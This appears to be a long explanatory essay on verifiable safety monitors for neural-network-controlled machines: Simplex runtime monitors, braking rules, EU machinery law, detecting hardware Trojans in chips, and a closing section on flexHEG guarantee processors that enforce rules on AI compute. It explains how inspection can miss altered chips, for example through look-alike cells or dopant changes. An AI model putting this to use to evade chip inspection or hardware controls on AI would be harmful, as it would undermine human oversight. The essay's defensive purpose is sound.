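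Many such monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1994 as a safe way to test new controllers on critical machines. In this design, an unverified high-performance controller, today often a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller, which engineers can verify, is ready to take over. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the safe controller when the machine gets too close to danger.

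The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. A car moving at full speed one meter from a wall can't brake in time, so the monitor must act much earlier. Engineers therefore have to work out which states the safe controller can recover from.

The safe controller can be simple because it doesn't have to do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to maintain or recover safety. A delivery robot's network may have to find an address, while its safe controller may only have to stop the robot. Similarly, a reactor's shutdown system only has to trip the reactor.

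The proofs cover only the monitor and the safe controller, so they stay valid when engineers retrain the network, as with the robot cage's interlock.

### Separating the network from the monitor

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026, first released in 2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues applied this plan to two machines run by neural networks. Each machine ran everything on a single multi-core chip. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divided the chip into two virtual computers. The "rich domain" ran the neural network on ordinary Linux, and the "safe domain" ran the monitor and the safe controller.

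The hypervisor gave each domain its own cores, memory and devices. Only the safe domain could drive the motors. It sent sensor readings to the network, received the network's command through shared memory, and either passed the command on or replaced it. The design therefore provides complete mediation as long as the hypervisor works.

This separation relies on software permissions, so a flaw in the hypervisor could give the network's side access to the motors. Many earlier designs put the two sides on separate computers, which avoids that risk but takes more space, weight and power. Nesti and colleagues did not try to break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company that makes it.

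### A pendulum that must stay upright

The first machine was a rod that pivoted freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller had to move the arm to keep the rod balanced upright. The network for this task had 769 weights. The safe controller had four fixed numbers. It multiplied each of the errors in two angles and two speeds by one of these numbers and added the results.

The monitor combined the same four quantities into an instability index. At 0 the rod was perfectly balanced, and below 1 the safe controller should have been able to recover it. A simplified index for the rod alone might be

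(angle / 10)² + (speed / 40)²

with the angle in degrees and the speed in degrees per second. A rod that leans 6 degrees and isn't moving has an index of 0.36. If it is also falling at 32 degrees per second, the index is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the monitor has to switch even though the angle is the same.

The safe controller kept control until the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers. In one test, somebody pushed the rod and the network's commands drove it towards falling. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back, and the network then took over again.

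The monitor also switched if the network's answer came late, so a slow network makes the machine perform worse but should not make it unsafe. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds allowed.

Nesti and colleagues had to estimate the region from which the safe controller can recover. They checked the estimate by simulating many starting points on the region's edge while varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%. The safe controller recovered every time, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

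The monitor checked only the current state, so in principle one bad command could have pushed the rod beyond recovery before the next check. The researchers left out a prediction of the next state because the system had little time and memory to spare, and they never saw this failure in their experiments. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes monitors that use a model of the machine to predict the next state. If the model is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too.

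### A rover in a corridor

The second machine was a small rover that had to drive about 20 meters through a corridor with two turns. It measured distances with LiDAR, which times the reflections of laser pulses. The safe domain reduced up to 300,000 points per scan to three distances (ahead, left and right), and the network turned these into a speed and a turning rate.

The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. The safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 meters per second when an obstacle entered the outer zone and to 1 meter per second when one entered the middle zone. If an obstacle entered the inner zone, the controller stopped the rover, which could continue only after a person acknowledged the stop.

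To test the front zones, the researchers replaced the network's commands with an order to drive at a wall at about 3 meters per second, the rover's top speed. The zones stopped the rover in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a third test, a simulated attacker doubled the speeds that the network requested. The rover swerved more, but the zones limited its speed and it reached the end without a collision.

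The side zones provide weaker evidence. The corridor was only about two meters wide, so the researchers kept these zones small to avoid needless stops. They considered this safe because the network's normal output could not exceed 1 meter per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, so that reason no longer applied, even though the rover hit nothing.

The rover's safe domain was also quite large. It ran a reduced version of Linux and ROS 2, a large collection of robot software that sometimes behaved in ways the researchers did not expect. The three-zone rule is simple enough to prove correct, but it would be hard to prove that all the underlying software would carry it out. A small separate circuit could apply the same rule without that software.

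### A braking rule

Nesti and colleagues set the rover's speed limits by experiment, because its wheels slipped on the floor. If a vehicle's brakes are predictable, engineers can calculate when it has to stop. The monitor applies the brakes if

distance < *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the deceleration.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 meters per second, and its brakes act after a delay of 0.2 seconds and then slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 meters during the delay. It then takes 2 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 5 meters per second, which adds 10 meters. The monitor must therefore brake by the time an obstacle is 12 meters away. At twice the speed, the distance is 4 + 40 = 44 meters.

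A fixed circuit can evaluate this rule with a few multiplications, a division, an addition and a comparison. Whether the vehicle stops in time depends on more than the circuit.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that behaves as the equation describes stops within the calculated distance | proof |
| The circuit computes the rule, and any rounding makes it brake earlier | proof |
| The network cannot override the brake command | proof for the design, inspection of the finished machine |
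| The whole delay is never longer than 0.2 seconds | proof or worst-case timing analysis, if the hardware permits one |
| The brakes achieve at least 5 m/s² | assumption, which engineers can support with tests |
| The measured speed is not too low and the measured distance is not too high | assumption about the sensors |
| The obstacle stands still or moves away | assumption about the world |
| The obstacle does not first appear less than 12 meters ahead | assumption about the world |
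| The vehicle does not speed up during the delay | assumption, unless the monitor also limits speed |

On a wet road, the brakes may slow the vehicle at only 2.5 meters per second squared. The vehicle then needs 22 meters to stop, and it hits an obstacle 12 meters away at about 7 meters per second, even though the circuit has worked as its designers proved it would.

The delay also has to include the time between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can be just over 12 meters from an obstacle at one check and about 11 meters away at the next, which is too late.

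The last row matters because the network might accelerate the vehicle during the 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. If it accelerates at 3 meters per second squared, the vehicle reaches 10.6 meters per second and needs about 13.3 meters to stop. A monitor that limits the speed to 10 meters per second prevents this, but it has to enforce the limit without relying on the network.

### When a neural network supplies the distance

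A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so many machines use a neural network to estimate it from its images. If the network's estimate is 50% too high, the vehicle in the example is only 8 meters from the obstacle when the estimate falls to 12 meters. After the 0.2-second delay, 6 meters remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6.3 meters per second.

Building the rule into a chip would not help, because its input would still come from the network. Apollo 14 had a similar problem, since its computer's fixed instructions still relied on input from a faulty button.

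The rule can allow for a known maximum error. If the estimate is never more than 20% too high, the monitor can brake at 12 × 1.2 = 14.4 meters. But someone has to establish that maximum for every scene the camera might record, and no margin is large enough if the network misses the obstacle completely. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani imagine such a failure on a forklift with automatic emergency braking. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the AI does not recognize a person, and the brake never engages.

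*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of partly automated cars that have public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying the person.

One design leaves the driving to neural networks but adds a separate obstacle detector that uses only LiDAR and geometry. On a flat road, neighboring laser beams hit points at nearly the same height. On an obstacle, the points rise steeply, so the detector looks for slopes above a threshold, set at 10 degrees in tests. The detector doesn't classify obstacles, because a car has to avoid hitting them whatever they are. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) reduces the task to finding the obstacle's distance within a bounded error and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

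Because the method is geometric, the researchers could prove which obstacles it detects. It detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its settings. Suppose *k* is 0.02, *b* is 0.1 meters, and the law requires cars to avoid anything taller than 0.4 meters. The detector then finds every such obstacle within (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.02 = 15 meters. A safety margin of 3 meters leaves 12 meters for stopping.

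Solving the braking rule for speed gives the highest safe speed for a stopping distance *D*:

*v* = √((*at*)² + 2*aD*) − *at*

With the same brakes and delay as before, the speed limit is √(1 + 120) − 1 = 10 meters per second. If fog reduces the detection range to 8 meters, 5 meters remain for stopping, and the limit falls to about 6 meters per second. Someone still has to set the minimum height, and a person lying on the road may be less than 0.4 meters high.

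The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by cars of the self-driving company Waymo, excluding obstacles too close for the proof to apply. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of the 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and counted none as missed, because they concluded that 153 had inaccurate labels and that the detector had split the other 10 into several pieces.

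The proof covers how the detector separates obstacles from the ground, but not how it groups points into obstacles or filters out noise. The guarantee against collisions applies to obstacles that stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. It also assumes that messages within the car always arrive on time. But the assumptions are far fewer and more specific than they would be for a neural network, so engineers can test or design around each one.

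### A fixed set of options

A Simplex monitor restricts a controller only when the machine approaches danger. The preprint *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) proposes restricting the controller at all times to a short list of actions fixed in hardware. Sudhakar, an independent researcher, has not yet built a prototype.

In this design, several small neural networks classify what a camera sees. One might classify an object and another the lighting. Each network sends the number of its most likely answer to an FPGA. The FPGA looks up the combination of answers in a table and activates one of a few outputs, each wired to a particular action. For a machine that inspects factory parts, the outputs could be "pass", "reject", "call a person" and "stop the line".

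A table of every combination of the networks' answers would often be far too large. Three networks with 10, 5 and 6 possible answers give 300 combinations, but 50 networks with 10 answers each give 10^50. The designer therefore lists only the combinations that should lead to an action, and the FPGA applies a default to the rest, such as calling a person or doing nothing.

Sudhakar gives a short proof that the machine can never take an action outside the list. Every command passes through the table, and every entry in the table is on the list. The proof holds even if someone tampers with the networks' weights. It assumes that the FPGA works, that the connection to it transmits data correctly, and that the electronics driving the motors or valves respond as they should. The table must also remain unchanged, which depends on who can access the FPGA's configuration port.

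The proof does not show that the machine chooses the right action from the list. If the networks mistake a cracked part for a sound one, the circuit passes it. The FPGA also does not receive each network's confidence, so it treats a 51% guess the same as a 99% one. Sudhakar states this limit and suggests adding an "uncertain" answer that leads to the default action.

A fixed list therefore works best when every action on it is tolerable at any time. Rejecting a good part, for example, wastes only a little money. Another of Sudhakar's examples is a medical device that can alert a doctor, give drug A or give drug B. Each dose may be safe on its own, but the basic design treats every camera image separately and doesn't count doses, so it could give drug A repeatedly. A fixed counter could prevent that, but somebody would have to think of it and choose the limit.

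Sudhakar also suggests writing a military drone's rules of engagement into its list of options, so that the circuit would have no option for a forbidden attack. But whether an attack is forbidden usually depends on the target. The same "engage" output can send the drone towards a soldier or a civilian, and the circuit relies on the neural networks to tell them apart.

### The cost of caution

A monitor can make a machine safer by stopping it more often, but if the stops are frequent, people may disconnect the monitor. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even if only one check in a million produces a false alarm, the machine stops needlessly about once every 28 hours.

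Some needless stops come from the rule itself. The design in *Perception Simplex* has no lane information, so it may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such stops by letting the safety system use a neural network's estimate of the lanes. The safety system still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in a neighboring lane.

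Safety engineers normally don't let a safety system rely on unverified information from a neural network. Bansal and colleagues argue that such reliance can be acceptable if the information is independent of the function that the safety system protects. In their counterexample, the safety system uses data from a network that also supplies the main obstacle detector. If that network erased a pedestrian from the data, both the safety system and the main detector could miss the person. The lane detector doesn't feed the obstacle detector, so its errors don't spread this way.

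They tested the idea in a simulator, after making the driving network blind to a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car collided in all ten runs when the network drove alone, while both the old and new safety designs stopped it every time. In an example run with the obstacle in the next lane, the car stalled after an emergency stop under the old design but finished the route under the new one.

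If the lane detector wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane and the driving network also misses it, the new design may only release the throttle where the old one would have braked. The researchers say the original guarantee never covered faults in lane detection, and they accept a small loss of robustness in exchange for fewer stops. That may be a good trade, but it makes the safety system depend partly on a neural network again.

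Another way to reduce stops is to let the network replace a rejected action. The safety system sends back which limit the action would violate, and the network generates another. The system checks the new action and brakes if that one also fails. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every action has to pass the same check. It requires a network that can use such information, and the one in the main experiments could not, so the researchers tested this part separately with different software.

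The approach becomes harder when a machine can't make itself safe by stopping, because the more the safe controller has to do, the harder it is to verify. When a drone's motors stop, it falls. A car that stops on a motorway may avoid the obstacle ahead and then be hit from behind, which the braking rule doesn't cover. The pendulum would also have fallen without control, so its safe controller had to keep it balanced. Four fixed numbers were enough to do that for a rod on a laboratory bench, but a safe controller for an aircraft would have to keep it flying, perhaps with a damaged wing, and eventually land it.

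### European law and safety standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains rules on machines that learn. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a directive from 2006.

Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes changes during the machine's learning phase. For example, a warehouse robot may learn a better route, but it must not learn to shorten its stopping distance to a dangerous length.

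Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" or varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must make it possible to correct such machines at all times to keep them safe. The regulation does not require hardwired limits, and a limit that nobody could ever correct might not comply. A replaceable chip could meet both requirements, and so could software that only authorized people can change.

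Another section, 1.1.9, requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any changes to it. A content check could help with this.

Annex I lists products that need special assessment procedures. Part A, which has the strictest procedures, includes safety components with self-evolving behavior that use machine learning to perform safety functions. When such a system is built into a machine, the entry covers only that system. Ordinary logic units for safety functions are in Part B. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to let a neural network control the machine and leave the safety functions to fixed logic.

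The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. It excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, which have their own rules, so it would not apply to the car in the braking example. The regulation would normally apply to the forklift that Ståhl and Romani describe.

The EU's AI Act would have added direct requirements for AI in machinery, but lawmakers changed this in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted the package in June, and the EU Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Ståhl and Romani object that the package removed machinery from the act's directly applicable rules for high-risk AI. They worry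 about workers' protection in the meantime, because the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), by contrast, criticizes the package as a largely cosmetic change to an act that demands too much.

Technical standards give engineers more detailed guidance than the law does. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants such as refineries. These systems use sensors, logic and valves to bring a plant to a safe state. Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the standard does not consider neural networks for these systems. This leaves engineers without an established way under the standard to show that a network is reliable enough, although the omission is not a ban.

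Fink and colleagues name three newer documents that do address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. These documents recommend formal verification for high-risk systems and describe how to turn a general safety requirement into a statement that a tool can check. This may take safety engineers, control engineers and proof specialists several rounds of work.

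A plant can still use a neural network for ordinary control. Fink and colleagues give the example of a system that should keep a temperature around 30 °C and must never let it exceed 60 °C. A network could handle the first requirement, while a conventional safety system with its own thermometer shuts the process down early enough to meet the second.

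## Inspecting a chip to see whether it was built as designed

The proof of a braking rule protects a vehicle only if the factory has built the circuit that the engineers designed.

The workers who made Apollo's rope modules could see the wires until the factory set them in epoxy. Nobody can inspect a modern chip by eye, because it can hold more than a million circuits in a square millimeter, beneath several layers of metal wiring.

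A chip can differ from its design by accident, as when a speck of dust breaks a wire, or because someone deliberately changed it. Most companies that design chips don't own a factory, so they send a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, a layout file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Someone could change the file on its way to the foundry or after it arrives. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip a hardware Trojan. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) knew of no reported case outside research. This is only mildly reassuring because companies that check their chips don't publish the problems they find, according to Andrew "bunnie" Huang's talk *IRIS*.

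### Electrical tests

The cheapest check is to run the finished chip. For a reactor's two-out-of-four vote, a technician can test every chip with all 16 input patterns without destroying any chips. This finds broken wires and any deliberate change that always affects the result.

Testing every input can miss a change that takes effect only after a certain time or a certain sequence of inputs. Such a change needs some form of memory, and a voting circuit has none, so it would help to know whether the chip contains parts that are not in the design. Larger circuits have too many cases to test them all. Many chips include a self-test, but Becker and colleagues point out that it is designed to find manufacturing defects, and that whoever alters the chip can alter the self-test too.

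### Taking a chip apart

A chip's transistors lie at the bottom, in the silicon, and the wiring is stacked above them in layers. Short vertical pieces of metal called vias connect one layer to the next. Designers usually assemble the circuit from a library of standard cells, each with a small job such as inverting a signal, rather than drawing transistors one by one. They fill the gaps with filler cells that perform no logic.

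A scanning electron microscope can show these cells clearly, but only at the surface of a sample, so inspectors have to remove whatever covers them. There are two ways to do this, and both destroy the chip. Inspectors can strip the wiring from above and photograph each layer in turn, or they can turn the chip over, mill away most of the silicon, dissolve the rest with a chemical, and photograph the cells from behind.

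Software then joins thousands of overlapping images, aligns them with the layout file, and compares each cell with a reference image of the cell type that the file specifies for that spot. Dirt can interfere with this comparison, because a hair or a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on a 28-nanometer chip, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains.

### Forty planted differences

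The main test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. One group planted differences between four chips and their layout files, and another had to find them without knowing where they were. The chips came from four generations of technology, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, each with smaller features than the last.

Nobody can rebuild a finished chip, so the first group changed the layout files, which produced the same mismatch as if the factory had departed from the file. Each chip differed from its file at ten random positions. At four of these positions, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed filler, and at the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells. In total, there were 40 differences among 3,410,580 cells.

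The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They found all 16 added logic cells, with 21 false alarms. Replaced cells were harder to find, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. The table gives the results for replaced cells, along with those from a newer method that *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) applied to the same images.

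| Technology | Cells on the chip | Puschner and colleagues: found | False alarms | Dorschel and colleagues: found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

A few hundred false alarms are tolerable because a person can check each one. The 5,000 false alarms arose because the newer method misclassified bright spots in the 65-nanometer images as vias.

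Photographing a chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and the comparison took another 2 to 5. The chips were small, though, and the 28-nanometer one took about 36 hours for just under one square millimeter. At that rate, a chip as large as Taalas' HC1, which is 815 square millimeters, would take one microscope about three and a half years.

These images also show only the bottom of the chip. If someone changed only the wires higher up, the cells would still match the file. HC1 stores its model in two layers of metal wiring, so a content check would reveal a wrong weight, but pictures of the transistors would not.

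### Cells that look the same

The Bochum researchers hoped that sharper images and better software would reveal the three missed cells. Dorschel and colleagues found them in the old images using better software. But they showed that finding all 24 replaced cells is less reassuring than it seems, because the Bochum group had chosen the replacements at random.

They measured how similar the different types of cell in each library are. For each type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared types that have the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the fraction of the distinct vias across both patterns that coincide, so 12 coinciding vias out of 16 give a score of 0.75, and identical patterns score 1.

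The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older libraries and 0.5 for the 28-nanometer one. The highest scores matter more than the averages. The 28-nanometer library has five pairs that score 1, the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries have one each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometer library scores 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. Confusing two such cells is about the worst mistake possible for safety logic, because an inverted signal can turn "trip" into "no trip".

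When two cells have identical vias, a method that compares vias cannot tell them apart, and cleaner images of the same kind would not help. The older method of comparing whole images did little better on such pairs. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as features shrink further. But they examined only four libraries, one from each generation, and they cite a study of a 55-nanometer library that found no identical patterns, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

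### Changes that leave the shapes alone

A transistor's behavior also depends on dopants, traces of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon to control how it conducts. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the dopants alone can compromise a circuit's security. The metal and the shapes stay as designed, so ordinary images match both the layout file and images of an unaltered chip. The researchers thought a special setup might reveal the dopants but would probably be impractical for millions of small transistors.

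In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made changes to a chip's dopants visible with an electron beam. The beam charges the surface it scans, and the dopants affect how easily the charge drains away, which makes areas look brighter or darker. On a purpose-made chip, the team could tell apart all four combinations of dopants that matter. With an ion beam, they could distinguish the combinations only partly, but well enough to detect the changes.

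The main drawback is the work involved. Inspectors have to photograph the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. If a metal layer takes two days, that layer could take a month. Dorschel and colleagues still regard imaging it across a whole chip as costly and difficult, and suggest doing so only where the need for assurance justifies the expense. They also think these images could distinguish some of the cells that look identical in ordinary ones.

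### How many chips to destroy

Inspection ruins a chip, so the buyer has to judge the one that goes into the machine by inspecting others from the same batch.

Suppose that 1% of the chips in a large batch are altered, and the buyer picks 100 at random and destroys them. The chance that the buyer finds no altered chips is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To get this below 5%, the buyer has to destroy about 300 chips. At 36 hours of imaging per chip, that is 450 days of work for one microscope. If only one chip in 1,000 is altered, a buyer who destroys 300 still has a 74% chance of finding none.

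The calculation assumes that inspection always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of them, independently for each chip, the 37% rises to about 61%. If all the altered chips contain the same change and the inspection method cannot detect it, the buyer could destroy the whole batch by inspecting it and still not find the change.

Sampling works much better against a change at the foundry. The foundry makes a whole run of chips from one set of masks, the stencils that define each layer, so a change to the layout file or the masks ends up in every chip. The buyer then needs to destroy only one chip to find the change, provided it shows in the images. A mixed batch is more likely to arise later, when somebody slips in chips from another source. The hardest case for sampling is one altered chip meant for one customer. If it is among 10,000 chips and the buyer destroys 100, the sample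 will miss it 99 times out of 100.

X-rays can image the inside of a chip in three dimensions without damaging it. But the method that resolves transistors needs a particle accelerator the size of a building, and few exist.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets infrared light through at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometers. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses this to see inside chips that are already soldered to a circuit board. Many chips are mounted with their wiring facing down and their bare silicon back facing up. The infrared light passes through the back, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors, and returns to a camera.

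An ordinary digital camera can photograph a chip through its silicon if someone removes the filter that blocks infrared light. At 1,000 nanometers, the camera's sensor has about a tenth of its normal sensitivity, and 0.3 millimeters of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the signal is about 100 times weaker than usual. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for that. In his 2024 talk, Huang put the cost at under €300 for a manual setup and about €5,000 for an automatic one. The automatic setup photographs a whole chip in minutes.

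This method is convenient, but its resolution is limited. In Huang's first images, each pixel covered between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometers, close to the limit imposed by the wavelength of the light. A logic gate in 28-nanometer technology is about 0.8 micrometers tall, smaller than a pixel. Large structures, such as blocks of memory and the circuits that connect the chip to the outside, are easy to recognize. Huang writes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that a program would have a reasonable chance of counting the individual gates on a 130-nanometer chip. On a 22-nanometer chip, the images can rule out the addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit.

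Infrared images reveal little about the upper wiring and nothing about dopants, and they cannot establish exactly which gates are present. Huang therefore wants to combine them with an electrical method called a scan test. The designer links all the chip's flip-flops into a chain. A tester loads a pattern of bits into the chain, lets the logic run for one step, and reads out the result, which shows how the gates between the flip-flops are connected. An altered chip could detect the test and output the results an unaltered chip would. But this would require extra gates, and a demanding enough test would require so many that the infrared image would show them.

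The argument is sensible, but the method is so far a plan. In 2024, Huang was still working on software to count the gates and had no proof of how many gates it takes to cheat a given test. He describes the confidence the combination provides as probabilistic.

Inspection has given a more definite result for memory, because memory is bulky and regular. A few undeclared kilobytes on a chip could hold hidden instructions that software might never find. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (May 2026), Huang compared infrared images of a 22-nanometer chip, the Baochip-1x, with its published design. The number of memory blocks matched. Within a block, he could count the columns of storage cells but not the rows, so someone able to redraw the block at the foundry might add a row unnoticed. Huang concludes that inspection reduces the possible hidden memory from several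 kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. The detailed images came from an expensive laser microscope, but he says even a simple home setup would show an additional block.

### Designing a chip for inspection

The Baochip-1x shows how a designer can make a chip easier to inspect, though Huang helped develop it and has an interest in its success. Its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed to infrared light, and most of the source for its computing logic is public, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the page where it went on sale in March 2026. Without the design, an inspector can only compare one chip with another. Polishing the back of the silicon to a mirror finish also makes the images clearer. Factories can do this easily but usually don't unless the customer asks.

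The designer can also avoid the cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine types in the five identical pairs of the 28-nanometer library. The circuit grew by 0.013%, and power use and timing got worse by less than 0.05%. A saboteur could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Makers of safety chips seem to have little reason not to do this, given how small the penalties are.

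Small safety circuits can also use larger, older transistors. A processor for AI needs the newest technology to be fast enough, but a circuit that compares two numbers ten times a second does not. On the chips in the Bochum experiment, a 90-nanometer cell took up about seven times the area of a 28-nanometer one. Photographing a safety circuit of 10,000 of the larger cells at the same rate would take about 45 minutes. The designer should also examine the cell library, because an older one is not always better. The 90-nanometer library had an identical pair of cells, but the newer 65-nanometer one had none.

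Adam Joseph, a reader of Huang's updates, suggested going further and drawing a 180-nanometer circuit at two or four times its normal size, so that an infrared camera could resolve every gate. Huang replied that a saboteur could still add gates of the smallest size, and that the wiring between gates would remain hard to see. Joseph then proposed covering all unused areas with a pattern in the lowest metal layer, which would leave no room to connect the small gates, but nobody in the exchange had tried it.

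A designer could build the simplest logic without a chip. The robot cage's interlock has three inputs, so a few relays on a board could implement it, with wires that anyone can follow by eye.

None of this helps with the most advanced processors. Some receive power through metal on the back, which blocks infrared light. Apart from X-rays, Huang knows of no reliable way to check whether a factory built them correctly. He would leave the processor uninspected and move the most sensitive functions to a separate chip that people can inspect. The same division suits a safety monitor, as long as the processor cannot bypass the monitor.

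### Design tools and custody

All these methods compare a chip with its layout file, so they assume the file is correct. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, and Dorschel and colleagues exclude dishonest employees, corrupted design software and malicious circuits bought from other companies. If a design tool has removed deliberate redundancy, as the NRC warns can happen, the chip will still match its file.

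A design proof usually doesn't cover the tools that turn the logic into a layout, so chip designers routinely run another program to check that the layout matches the circuit diagram. Like Framatome's checker, this program should share no code with the tools it checks. The check extends the proof to the layout file, which inspectors can then compare with microscope images of the chip. A cryptographic hash can confirm that the foundry received that file unchanged.

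Dorschel and colleagues recommend securing the transfer in this way, restricting who can open the file, and logging every change before spending money on microscopes. These controls cost little and remove many opportunities for tampering, but they work only if people follow them. Sampling also depends on people following the right procedure. If the supplier chooses which chips to send for inspection, it can choose good ones, so the buyer should pick them at random after delivery.

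Someone could tamper with the chip on its way to the machine. Huang notes that people expect downloaded software to be checked for changes made in transit, yet trust any courier with a parcel of electronics. Customers can also buy a product, modify it and return it to the shop, where few employees could tell. He points out that hardware has no equivalent of a hash, which would quickly confirm just before use that a device is the intended one. Sending a chip away for X-ray imaging makes this worse, because more people handle it on the way back.

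Infrared inspection comes closest to solving the problem, since the owner can do it after the chip is on its board. But a safety circuit may stay in service for decades, and a technician can replace the board with only a screwdriver the day after the inspection. So the owner has to repeat the inspection from time to time, or keep the board behind a lock or in an enclosure that reveals tampering.

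## Guards and off switches built into AI hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure for the chips that train and run the most advanced AI models. The design, called flexHEG, seals a second processor in with the AI chip to check how people use the chip. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work.

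The rover's monitor protected people from one machine. FlexHEG is meant to let companies and countries that distrust one another make promises about AI that the others can check. For example, two states might agree not to train models above a certain size. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its code.

### A second processor in the same box

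The AI chip, its memory and the second processor, called the guarantee processor, share one sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can read all data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. It can also read some of the chip's internal state. It has an accurate clock and uses a secret key to sign statements about what it has observed, so outsiders can check which device the statements came from.

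To block a forbidden use, the guarantee processor needs control over the AI chip as well as information about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an interlock that gives the processor direct access to the AI chip's data path. One way to build it is to replace the network interface controller, the component through which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so blocking the data at this component stops the training. This works even if someone has tampered with the AI chip's software.

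The interlock on the robot cage had the same advantage, because the motor's power had to pass through it. But a model can run on chips without a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the most advanced AI, which needs large numbers of special chips from a few suppliers.

### Counting, locating and licensing

One possible rule limits the total computation used to train a model. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs 8.64 × 10^21 operations. Ten thousand chips perform 8.64 × 10^25 and stay within the limit, while 12,000 chips perform 1.04 × 10^26 and exceed it. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and send a signed total to the others. The processors could then jointly sign a statement that the sum is below the limit,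 without revealing the sum or anything else about the model.

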